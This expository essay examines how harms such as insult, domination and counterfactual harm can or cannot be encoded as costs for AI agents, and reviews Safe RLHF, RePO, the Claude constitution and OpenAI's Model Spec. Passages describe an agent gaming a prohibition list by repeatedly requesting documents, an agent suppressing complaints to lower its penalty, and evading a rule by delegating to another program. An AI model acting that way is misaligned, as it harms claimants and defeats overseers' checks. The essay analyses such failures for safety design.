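The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes use the term *expressive harm* for cases where someone acts towards a person on principles that convey contempt, disregard or some other unfitting attitude. If your neighbours toss beer bottles onto your lawn, they slight you as well as leaving you litter to pick up, whereas if the wind blows the same bottles out of their bin, you only have the litter.

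In separate work on equality, Anderson imagines a state that compensates people for bad luck and explains each payment in a letter. It tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than other people's. This insults them, but a cost that counts only lost income is zero because the money arrives in full.

Anderson and Pildes hold that such harm does not require bad intentions. They describe a white hotel guest who hands his car keys to the first Black man he sees near the door, taking him for a valet, although the man wears a business suit and carries a briefcase. The guest meant no offence but still insulted him. An act's meaning depends on how it fits with a community's history and other practices, so the victim's reaction does not settle it either, and people may recognise it only later. Many men in American offices used to compliment female colleagues on their looks and thought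 it respectful, until feminists pointed out what it implied about women's place at work.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman applies a similar idea to discrimination. A school principal who seats Black pupils on one side of the hall and white pupils on the other demeans people, even if the seats are equally good, while one who seats pupils by the first letter of their surname does not.

#### What the state would have to contain

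A designer can begin by including the stated reason in the definition of each action. "Refuse because a bank statement is missing" and "refuse because people from your estate cheat" are then different actions, and only the second needs a cost. But an office can state the first reason while acting on the second.

The real reason for a refusal may appear only in how the office treats other people. Suppose Ben lives on the estate and his bank statement is missing. An even-handed policy refuses everyone whose statement is missing, while a prejudiced one refuses only those who live on the estate. Only the prejudiced policy demeans Ben, but both refuse him in the same state and by the same action, so any per-step cost gives his refusal the same number under both.

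In the earlier problem, memory was enough for the office to treat two like applicants alike, because it could compare the second decision with the first. Memory may not help here. The policy is prejudiced because of how it would have treated someone from outside the estate who applied with a missing statement, and if no such person has ever applied, there is no earlier decision to record.

Budgets can help if both kinds of claim do arrive. Let μ_E and μ_O be the expected numbers of claims with missing statements from the estate and from outside it, and suppose the policy cannot affect them. The designer can require

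$$\frac{x_\pi(E,\text{refuse})}{\mu_E}-\frac{x_\pi(O,\text{refuse})}{\mu_O}\le 0.$$

This constraint is linear in the occupancy measure, like demographic parity, and it excludes the prejudiced policy. If no such claims come from outside the estate, μ_O is zero and the second fraction is undefined. An auditor would then have to test the policy on invented claims. The constraint also accepts an office that refuses everyone out of equal contempt for all claimants.

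Representing social meaning would require a much larger state that records which groups the community has excluded and what particular words have come to imply. A table of costs could then, in principle, assign the right number to every act. But somebody would have to make each judgement in advance, and the judgements would change. For example, a form that asks a married woman for her husband's occupation was once routine and would now strike many people as insulting.

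The legal scholar Matthew Adler doubts that expression is a harm in itself. In his view, a stigmatising statement by a government harms people only if it damages their well-being. If he is right, a designer can ignore meaning and measure effects, such as distress or the number of people who stop applying. Measuring effects would probably capture much of what matters in a benefits office, but it would miss a note in a private file that calls a claimant a scrounger, if she never learns of it and nobody acts on it. It would also assign a lower cost to insulting people who have grown used to contempt, which seems a strong reason not to rely on effects alone.

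### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because she depends on his staying kind. An official who could stop any payment dominates claimants in the same way, even if he never stops one.

Anderson similarly thinks that the point of equality is for people to live together as equals, with nobody at another's mercy, and that equal shares matter mainly as a means to this. Two offices that make identical payments can therefore differ in how equal their claimants are.

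A summed cost that penalizes stopping payments cannot distinguish an office that lacks the power to stop them at will from one that has this power but never uses it. In both cases, the act's entry in the occupancy measure is zero, so the penalty adds nothing to the sum.

#### Tasks about what is possible

Skalse and Abate study goals of this kind, which they call *modal tasks*. They distinguish facts about what happens from facts about what can or must happen. For example, "nothing can travel faster than light" is a stronger claim than "nothing travels faster than light". Their main example of a modal task is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

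An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action. A modal reward R^◇(s, a, τ) also depends on the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Skalse and Abate prove two things about it. If the states, the actions and τ are all fixed, some ordinary reward ranks every policy in the same way. The proof is a substitution:

$$R(s,a)=R^{\Diamond}(s,a,\tau).$$

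But no single ordinary reward does this for every possible τ, unless the modal reward is trivial, meaning that one ordinary reward would give the same rankings everywhere.

Suppose an official at desk A can stop a claimant's payments, but a tribunal can restore them within a day. Sending a claim to desk A should have a cost of 0. If the government abolishes the tribunal, the same action leaves the claimant at the official's mercy and should have a cost of, say, 1. A designer who knows which rules are in force can write the correct number, but no single table of costs is correct for both situations.

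Tabulating the possibilities therefore escapes the theorem in one known environment. Skalse and Abate think this is not enough, because the designer would have to list by hand every state from which the agent can get back, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped. Their objection is stronger for a robot in an unfamiliar building than for a benefits office, where statutes and computer permissions already determine who can stop a payment. The greater danger for the office is an outdated table. A software update that lets junior staff suspend payments may change nobody's income that day, and every cost in the table stays the same.

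#### The kind official

A deeper problem with using modal tasks for domination is that, in a model with one agent, they cannot distinguish an official who would never stop a payment from one who has no power to stop it. Skalse and Abate define possibility by the transition function τ. The official is part of the environment, so τ describes what he will do, and the probability that he stops a payment is zero in both cases.

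To represent the official's power, the designer has to model him as a second decision-maker with his own actions. She can then ask what he could do to Ann if he wanted to, instead of predicting what he will do. People who ask for a right of appeal against an official they have no reason to distrust are also asking what he could do.

Sometimes the agent itself holds the power. Suppose the office's program can stop any payment without appeal and has no action that would give this power up. Claimants are then equally subject to the power under every policy. A cost for having it would therefore be the same under every policy, and a budget would permit either all of them or none. The remedy is to change what the program can do, by deleting the action that stops payments or by letting a tribunal reverse it.

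#### Learning what could happen

Skalse and Abate sketch a way for an agent to learn modal tasks without a table. Besides learning its main task, the agent estimates how well it could perform some other task from each state. They call this estimate an *affordance*. To keep an agent away from states where something unsafe could soon happen, they suggest a side task that gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7. The estimate is then 1 if the agent can reach an unsafe state in one action, 0.7 if it needs two, and about 0.04 if it needs ten. The agent subtracts this estimate from its ordinary reward.

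For the office, the side task might be to cut Ann off with no way to appeal. The designer would not have to list the dangerous states, and the estimates could adjust if the rules changed. But the argument that the estimates become accurate assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including cutting people off. The office would therefore have to learn in a simulation, and it would end up knowing the fastest way to cut Ann off. Skalse and Abate only outline the method and leave building and testing it to others.

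### Harm compared with what would have happened

Some harms do not show in the outcome because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent, so the survival rate is 80 percent under both treatments.

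| | Recover | Die, but would have recovered untreated | Recover, but would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |

The two treatments have the same recovery rate, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. A benefits office could face the same choice. Suppose its old procedure paid half of all eligible claimants, and two new programs would each pay 80 percent. One program pays everyone the old procedure would have paid, while the other refuses some of them.

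Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected loss compared with a *default action*, such as giving no treatment:

$$h(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;U(\text{outcome under the default})-U(\text{outcome under }a)\big)\big].$$

Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and the gain in expected utility over the default is benefit minus harm. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments, since treatment 1 gives 0.3 − 0 and treatment 2 gives 0.4 − 0.1. Someone who only maximises expected utility is therefore always willing to cause more harm for an equal increase in benefit. They propose subtracting an extra λh(a) from the utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

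They applied this to a statistical model, built from randomised trials, of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. Compared with the most effective dose, a slightly lower one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the improvement in symptoms by only 2 percent.

Aversion to harm is also different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment for Alice and can multiply her stake, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and if it is averse enough to risk it cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces Alice's expected return.

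#### Why outcomes are not enough

If the designer knows how the treatments work, she can turn counterfactual harm into an ordinary per-step cost by assigning 0 to treatment 1 and 0.1 to treatment 2. But this can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a second hospital has a different strain of the disease, and the treatments' properties are swapped, so treatment 1 now kills 20 percent of patients and treatment 2 is harmless. Each still has a recovery rate of 80 percent.

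An agent that scores only treatments and outcomes sees the same statistics in both hospitals, so it ranks the treatments the same way in both, even if it retrains from scratch in the second. A preference for treatment 1 is right in the first hospital but needlessly harmful in the second. A heavier penalty for deaths that follow treatment 2 corrects the agent's choice in the first hospital but causes the mistake in the second.

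Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, as ordinary rewards do. Suppose the user's utility depends to some degree on outcomes for the default action and at least two others. They prove that, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will then make the objective favour an action even though another is at least as useful and does less harm. The result has to be read as applying only to objectives that can favour something other than the default, since the default does no harm by definition and an agent that always chose it would do none.

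As with modal tasks, a table of costs works for one known environment and fails across environments. But counterfactual harm is harder to tabulate, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. In a perfect trial of treatment 2, 80 percent of patients would recover with it and 50 percent without it. Given only those figures, the treatment could kill anywhere from zero to 20 percent of patients who would otherwise have lived, measured as a share of all patients. The 10 percent figure assumes that the treatment kills the same proportion of those who would have recovered without it as of those who would not.

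Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, show that such data determine how any two policies compare on a counterfactual cost if and only if the cost is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of only one possible decision. This result assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision a person received was unrelated to how they would respond.

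One of their examples is a judge who can release, supervise or detain someone awaiting trial. A charge for detaining a person who would have committed no crime if released depends only on what that person would do if released. If 80 percent of people in the defendant's position would commit no crime if released and the charge is 5, detention has an extra expected cost of 4, which the designer can enter as an ordinary per-step cost. A charge for releasing someone whose crime supervision would have prevented depends on what the same person would do both if released and if supervised, and no experiment reveals both.

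A benefits office could therefore learn the cost of needlessly harsh decisions from data, for example by estimating how many of the people it investigates would have been honest without an investigation. To learn how many people a new program refused that the old one would have paid, it would have to run both programs on the same claims. This is easy with programs but impossible with medical treatments, so this sort of harm is easier to measure in an office than in a hospital.

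#### Objections to counterfactual harm

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Harm* that ranking treatments this way can be circular. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth die and the rest still have the latent disease. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively drug-resistant form. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form. At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half would do better with weak ones than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

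No table of fixed costs can reproduce a circular ranking. But this circle arises because the comparison counts how many patients do worse, not how much worse they do, and because each new treatment becomes the baseline for the next. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of the loss and can be used with one default throughout, which gives every treatment a single number. The objection is stronger against the common practice of comparing each new treatment with the current standard. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce a circle. If survival is the only measure of utility, though, their method cannot distinguish between two treatments that doctors regard as different.

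*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) answers another objection, raised by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. In a game of Russian roulette, a player chooses between a revolver that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose a life saved by choosing the safer revolver counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the other. If the two outcomes are independent, the safer revolver scores ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42 and the more dangerous one scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, so the formula ranks the more dangerous revolver higher.

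Koch and colleagues reply that a preference with the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose 5/6 of arrested people would commit no new crime if a judge released them, and 6/7 would commit none if the judge required cash bail. If each person's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a new crime for 14 percent of people and causes one for 12 percent. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if prospects include what would have happened under each decision, but may violate them if prospects include only what did happen.

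This answers the charge of incoherence, but a designer still needs a way to decide when the extra weight is appropriate. The bail case has an obvious default, which is to leave the person alone, whereas neither option in the revolver case leaves anyone alone.

The choice of default is another problem. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that gives the patient a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Most people would say the doctor harmed the patient but was not to blame. Likewise, if an office took its own standard procedure as the default, following it could never count as harm under this definition.

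Comparing outcomes also fails when something else would have caused the same loss. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp which rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died either way, but the drone still harmed them. Similarly, if the office wrongly stops Ben's payment on Monday and his bank would have wrongly frozen his account on Tuesday, a simple comparison attributes only one day's loss to the office. A more complex definition by Richens and colleagues follows particular causal paths and can handle such cases, but their critics point out that it gives no rule for choosing the paths.

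The verdict can also depend on which options the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence and hitting the other car, and concludes that hitting the fence prevented something worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered round the obstacle. Their analysis makes the disagreement precise but does not settle it. In a benefits office, a designer who lists only "pay" and "refuse" leaves out telephoning the claimant, so the model cannot count the failure to call as a harm.

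### Lists of humiliating acts

A designer who cannot measure dignity can still ban acts that usually violate it. The list might include asking about illness at an open counter, searching a home without notice and accusing someone of fraud by letter before anyone has checked. A zero budget encodes such a list exactly. Anyone can check whether the office obeys it, and people who disagree about what dignity is may still agree on most entries.

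Such a list covers only the acts its writers foresaw. Suppose the office earns a point for each closed claim and is forbidden to send accusing letters. It may discover that asking for the same bank statement five times makes many people give up. Each request looks harmless, and the list doesn't forbid it. Once somebody noticed this trick, they could catch it by adding a count of requests to the state, but the office could then find another.

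Entries also need exceptions. Asking someone to undress is humiliating at a benefits counter but ordinary in a medical examination. A claimant with a bad back may prefer to answer one question at the counter and go home, and forcing her to wait for a private room would not protect her dignity. The designer can write such exceptions into the cost if the state includes the setting and the claimant's wishes.

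Counting conditions is a better proxy for domination than listing acts, because a list of acts does not limit power that the office never uses. The designer could assign a cost of 1 to every week in which somebody can stop a claimant's payment without giving a reason or facing an appeal. An auditor can check this against the office's rules and computer permissions. The cost should also depend on how long an appeal takes, since a right to get the money back after forty weeks is little protection for someone who has to pay rent this month.

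Asking claimants how the office treated them would reveal things missing from a list. Their answers are better used to extend the list than as the cost itself, because people who have given up on the office will not be there to answer, and an agent penalized for each complaint could reduce its cost by making complaints harder to file.

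## Harm costs learned from human judgements in language models

In the examples so far, a designer could write down a cost for each decision the benefits office might make. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nobody can list everything it might write. Developers therefore collect judgements from people or other models on a sample of its answers, and train a separate model to predict those judgements. The predictions serve as rewards or costs.

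The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated harm from helpfulness and framed the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), with helpfulness as the reward and harm as the cost.

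### From comparisons to a cost

Raters at a labelling firm first marked each question-answer pair as safe or harmful. A pair was safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including discrimination, privacy violations, financial crime and child abuse. The raters then compared answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

A cost model C learns from both kinds of judgement. Its numbers have to predict the comparisons through the formula

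$$P(\text{answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_1-C_2)}}.$$

If two answers' costs differ by 1, the model predicts that raters will pick the answer with the higher cost as more harmful 73 percent of the time. If they differ by 2.2, it predicts 90 percent. The safety labels set the zero point, so harmful answers should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

These costs measure how reliably raters can tell which of two answers is more harmful, not how much more harmful it is. Suppose 99 percent of raters judge instructions for poisoning someone more harmful than a recipe, and the same share judge a rude reply more harmful than a polite one. From those comparisons alone, the difference in cost is about 4.6 for both pairs. Comparing the poisoning instructions with the rude reply would give them different costs, but the gap would still reflect only how often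 raters agreed. Averaging these costs therefore doesn't give an average amount of harm.

During training, the state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the whole cost is assigned at the last token. The cost can depend on everything in the answer, because the state contains all of it. But Dai and colleagues worked only with single questions and answers, so their cost could not capture harm that builds up over a conversation.

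At first, the safety requirement was that every answer have a harm cost C ≤ 0. This is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so the researchers instead limited the average cost over all questions and answers. The average had to be at most 0 in the first round of training and at most −3 in the next two. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find questions that still drew harmful answers, and added these to the training set.

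The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model even for 2023. Over the three rounds, the share of its answers that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent on the researchers' own test set, and raters also found the answers more helpful. A multiplier that adjusted during training worked better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones improved both, but by less than the adjusting multiplier did. This agrees with Szepesvári's warning about fixing the multiplier in advance.

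### Very safe answers that pay for harmful ones

A limit on the average cost lets low-cost answers offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model answers one question at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful.

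The same arithmetic can put all the harm on one group of people. Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot that gets 90 percent of its questions in English and 10 percent in Polish, and its English answers cost −10 each. If b is the cost of each Polish answer, the limit requires

$$0.9\times(-10)+0.1\times b\le 0,\quad\text{so}\quad b\le 90.$$

If half of the questions were in Polish, b could be at most 10. The smaller the group, the more harmful the answers it may get.

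Negative costs make this compensation possible. An answer about opening hours is harmless whether its cost is −1 or −10, but lowering the cost to −10 allows more harm in other answers. A designer who encodes a ban has to avoid negative costs for the same reason. Peng, Guo and colleagues add that compensation can leave some answers needlessly restrictive while others stay unsafe.

Setting a separate harm limit for each language stops harmless English answers from offsetting harmful Polish ones. Within each language, though, harmless answers about opening hours can still offset harmful answers about eviction.

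### A limit on every answer

Rectified policy optimization (RePO), the method that Peng, Guo and colleagues propose, replaces every negative cost with zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C)\big]\le 0.$$

This leaves nothing to offset a violation, as with a zero budget on a forbidden act, so every answer the model might give must have a cost of at most 0. In the two-question example, the costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 is over the limit. The algorithm trains only for helpfulness on answers that are already safe, and adds a penalty for harm on the others.

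As with other zero budgets, nothing lowers the penalty during training, so the researchers capped it. The cap keeps training stable, but it also means that enough helpfulness can again outweigh an answer's harm.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The third column gives the share of answers with a predicted cost of at most 0. The last column gives the share that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged safe.

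| Model and training | Average cost | Within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Llama3.2-3B shows the compensation most clearly. After Safe RLHF, its average cost was far below the limit of 0, yet almost a quarter of its answers were above it. A further experiment started from a model that met the average limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. RePO also made both models slightly more helpful by the reward model's measure, while Safe RLHF made them less helpful.

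The third column probably makes every method look better than it is, because the cost model that scored the answers was also used to train the models. GPT-4 found far more unsafe answers, though mostly on other questions. A limit on each answer also depends on how accurately its cost is predicted. On test data, the cost models of Dai and colleagues gave between 4 and 16 percent of answers a cost with the wrong sign.

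Later work has changed other parts of the method. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides a larger set of separate judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, and distinguishes levels of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the moving multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and aims to provide one. Such a guarantee covers only the average harm cost, so some people can still receive answers above the limit.

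### What a rater can see in one answer

As defined, the 14 categories cover a good deal of fairness and rights. The discrimination category includes unequal treatment and violations of individual rights, and another covers unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The safety label also prevents some trade-offs, because an answer that is harmful in one category counts as harmful even if it is harmless in the other 13. But a rater judges one answer, or compares two answers to the same question, and many of these harms are not visible in one or two answers.

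Suppose Ann and Ben each ask the office's chatbot how to appeal against a refusal. Ben gets a list of steps and a deadline. Ann, whose name sounds foreign, gets a polite reply saying that appeals take a long time and rarely succeed. Both replies may be accurate, and a rater who sees only Ann's has no reason to call it harmful. The unfairness is in the difference between the replies, and the raters never compare answers to different people.

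Giving raters a different task would help, but adding more raters would not. The developer could send the chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in the name, and ask raters whether the two answers are equally useful. She could also mark every answer that explains how to appeal, and limit how much the rate of such answers differs between groups, as with loan offers. Both methods require her to decide beforehand which groups to compare.

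Rights present a different obstacle, because whether an answer violates a right often depends on facts outside the answer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how the company's models should behave. A user once told the model that she was pregnant, and now asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. If it did, a rater who had not seen the earlier conversation might find the draft warm and harmless.

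Insults are easier to judge because contempt usually shows in the words. But the label puts an insult to a claimant on the same scale as advice on drug dealing, and if the limit applies to the average, enough harmless answers can offset either.

### When raters disagree

The raters for Safe RLHF agreed with one another on 66.53 percent of judgements about which of two answers was more harmful; random guesses would agree half the time. Agreement was lower, at 61.65 percent, when raters gave a single overall preference, so some of their disagreement was about how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Most of the disagreement remained when raters judged harm separately.

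The researchers also selected raters who agreed with them. About 200 people applied, and the team kept 70, all of whom had matched at least 90 percent of its own answers in a test. The team then checked a sample of each batch of work and accepted the batch only if it agreed with 90 percent of the sample. These checks remove careless work, but they may also remove people who see a harm that the researchers do not.

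Fitting one cost to divided opinions can turn a harm into a credit. Suppose 40 percent of raters label an answer harmful and 60 percent label it safe. If the cost model fits these labels alone, it assigns

$$C=\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx-0.41.$$

The answer counts as safe, and under a limit on average cost it also allows slightly more harm in other answers. That is troubling if the 40 percent are mostly people whom the answer demeans and the rest have never been the target of such a remark. RePO would also accept the answer, because its cost is below 0.

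There is less evidence about which people disagree. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) presents moral scenarios that Asian and European groups of annotators judged differently. In some of them, the combined verdict of four language models differed from both groups' judgements, so replacing raters with models does not resolve the disagreement. These are selected cases, so they do not show how often such disagreements occur.

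A developer could fit a separate cost for each group of raters and require an answer to satisfy all of them. This would protect a minority whose objections the majority overlooks. But it would also give each group a veto, so a group that objects to any mention of contraception could stop the chatbot from giving ordinary medical advice.

### Preferences and standards

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more general philosophical objection to this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. A preference records which of two things someone chose but not why, and a single utility scale works only if all values can be compared. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

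A cost model fitted to comparisons learns which answer raters judged more harmful, but not why. Two raters may pick the same answer, one because it breaks a confidence and the other because it is crude. If the person concerned later consents to the disclosure, only the first rater's objection no longer applies. A standard for the role the language model fills would deal with such cases directly. People expect a benefits clerk, for example, to give reasons for a refusal and to keep files private, whatever the average rater prefers.

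Safe RLHF's raters applied written guidelines on 14 kinds of harm. A defender of the method can argue that these guidelines are already a standard, and that the comparisons only measured how well each answer met it, not the raters' tastes. The defender can add that someone has to judge particular answers under any standard, including one that every claimant helped to write. This argument defends the labels persuasively, but it is less persuasive about the training, which merges all 14 kinds of harm into one number and then averages that number over everyone who asks a question.

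### Prohibitions in writing

AI companies now also publish documents on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct Anthropic intends for its model Claude. It has a short list of *hard constraints*, such as never giving significant help with a biological weapons attack, but for most other questions of harm, Anthropic wants Claude to use judgement in weighing the values at stake.

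The hard constraints apply to Claude's own acts. Claude must not help with such an attack, but the constraint does not give it the goal of preventing attacks by others. It must also keep to a constraint now even if it expects that doing so will lead developers to retrain it to break one later. These are side constraints in Nozick's sense, and they lead to the same answer as his view in the case of the faulty software that will leak two records tomorrow. Claude can obey all of them at once because it can always refuse.

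Few of the harms in a benefits office come under the hard constraints. Claude has to weigh values such as privacy and equal treatment against other considerations, which can outweigh them. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes that the constitution also ranks its priorities and distinguishes "strong" duties from weaker ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He points out that the constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of users'.

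OpenAI's Model Spec, as updated on 29 October 2026, has five values, one of which is to minimise harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, so a single value covers both prohibitions and harms to be weighed.

The Model Spec ranks its rules by who may override them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains the levels:

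- Root-level rules come only from the Model Spec itself, and neither developers nor users can override them. OpenAI describes such rules as "mostly prohibitive".
- A user can override user-level rules by explicitly asking for something else.
- Guidelines are weak defaults, which can give way when the context implies that the user wants something different.

This is a ranking of authority, not of harms. A user-level rule works like a right that its holder can waive, which suits rules that protect the user better than rules that protect other people. The October update moved the rule on controlling an agent's side effects from the root level to the user level, but side effects often fall on people outside the conversation who have not waived any protection. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment that it makes no practical difference.

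Another addition bars the model from getting round a restriction by delegating the act or doing it indirectly. Without this rule, an agent whose costs covered only its own actions could ask a second program to release Ann's record and incur no cost.

### What training makes of a rule

A rule in a published document describes intended behaviour. According to KIberblick, OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic uses its constitution in training by having Claude criticise and revise its own answers according to the written principles, Fortune (2026) reports. The constitution therefore influences the model more directly than a policy statement would, but the model still learns even an absolute prohibition from many examples of better and worse answers.

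In 2024, Tennant and colleagues took a more direct approach and trained language-model agents on rewards taken from moral theories. Their agents played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs. The duty-based reward penalises an agent for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.

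Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. A reward based on the sum always favours cooperating, which gives a total of 6 rather than 4 with a cooperator, and 4 rather than 2 with a defector. The duty-based reward penalises defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, but it favours neither move against one who has just defected. The agent therefore has to remember its partner's last move. Like any penalty, this one doesn't deter an agent that gains enough by defecting.

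The trained agents applied their moral frameworks in other games as well. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how much this shows, because those games resembled the ones in training. The method also rewarded only the agents' choices, not their reasoning, so the paper notes that it is hard to tell how they reached a decision. An agent that has learned not to defect in a game may have learned nothing about keeping a claimant's file private. A broader test would train models on whole moral theories and evaluate them on ordinary requests. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) sets up such a test, training separate models on consequentialist, Kantian and Aristotelian constitutions with the same number of examples for each.

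Such training can make a forbidden answer very rare, but it can't enforce a strict zero budget, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability above zero. If a model gives a forbidden answer to one in ten million requests, a billion requests will produce about a hundred. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model answers. A check that blocks forbidden answers works like deleting an action from the office's list of options, except that it has to detect the forbidden answer however the model words it.
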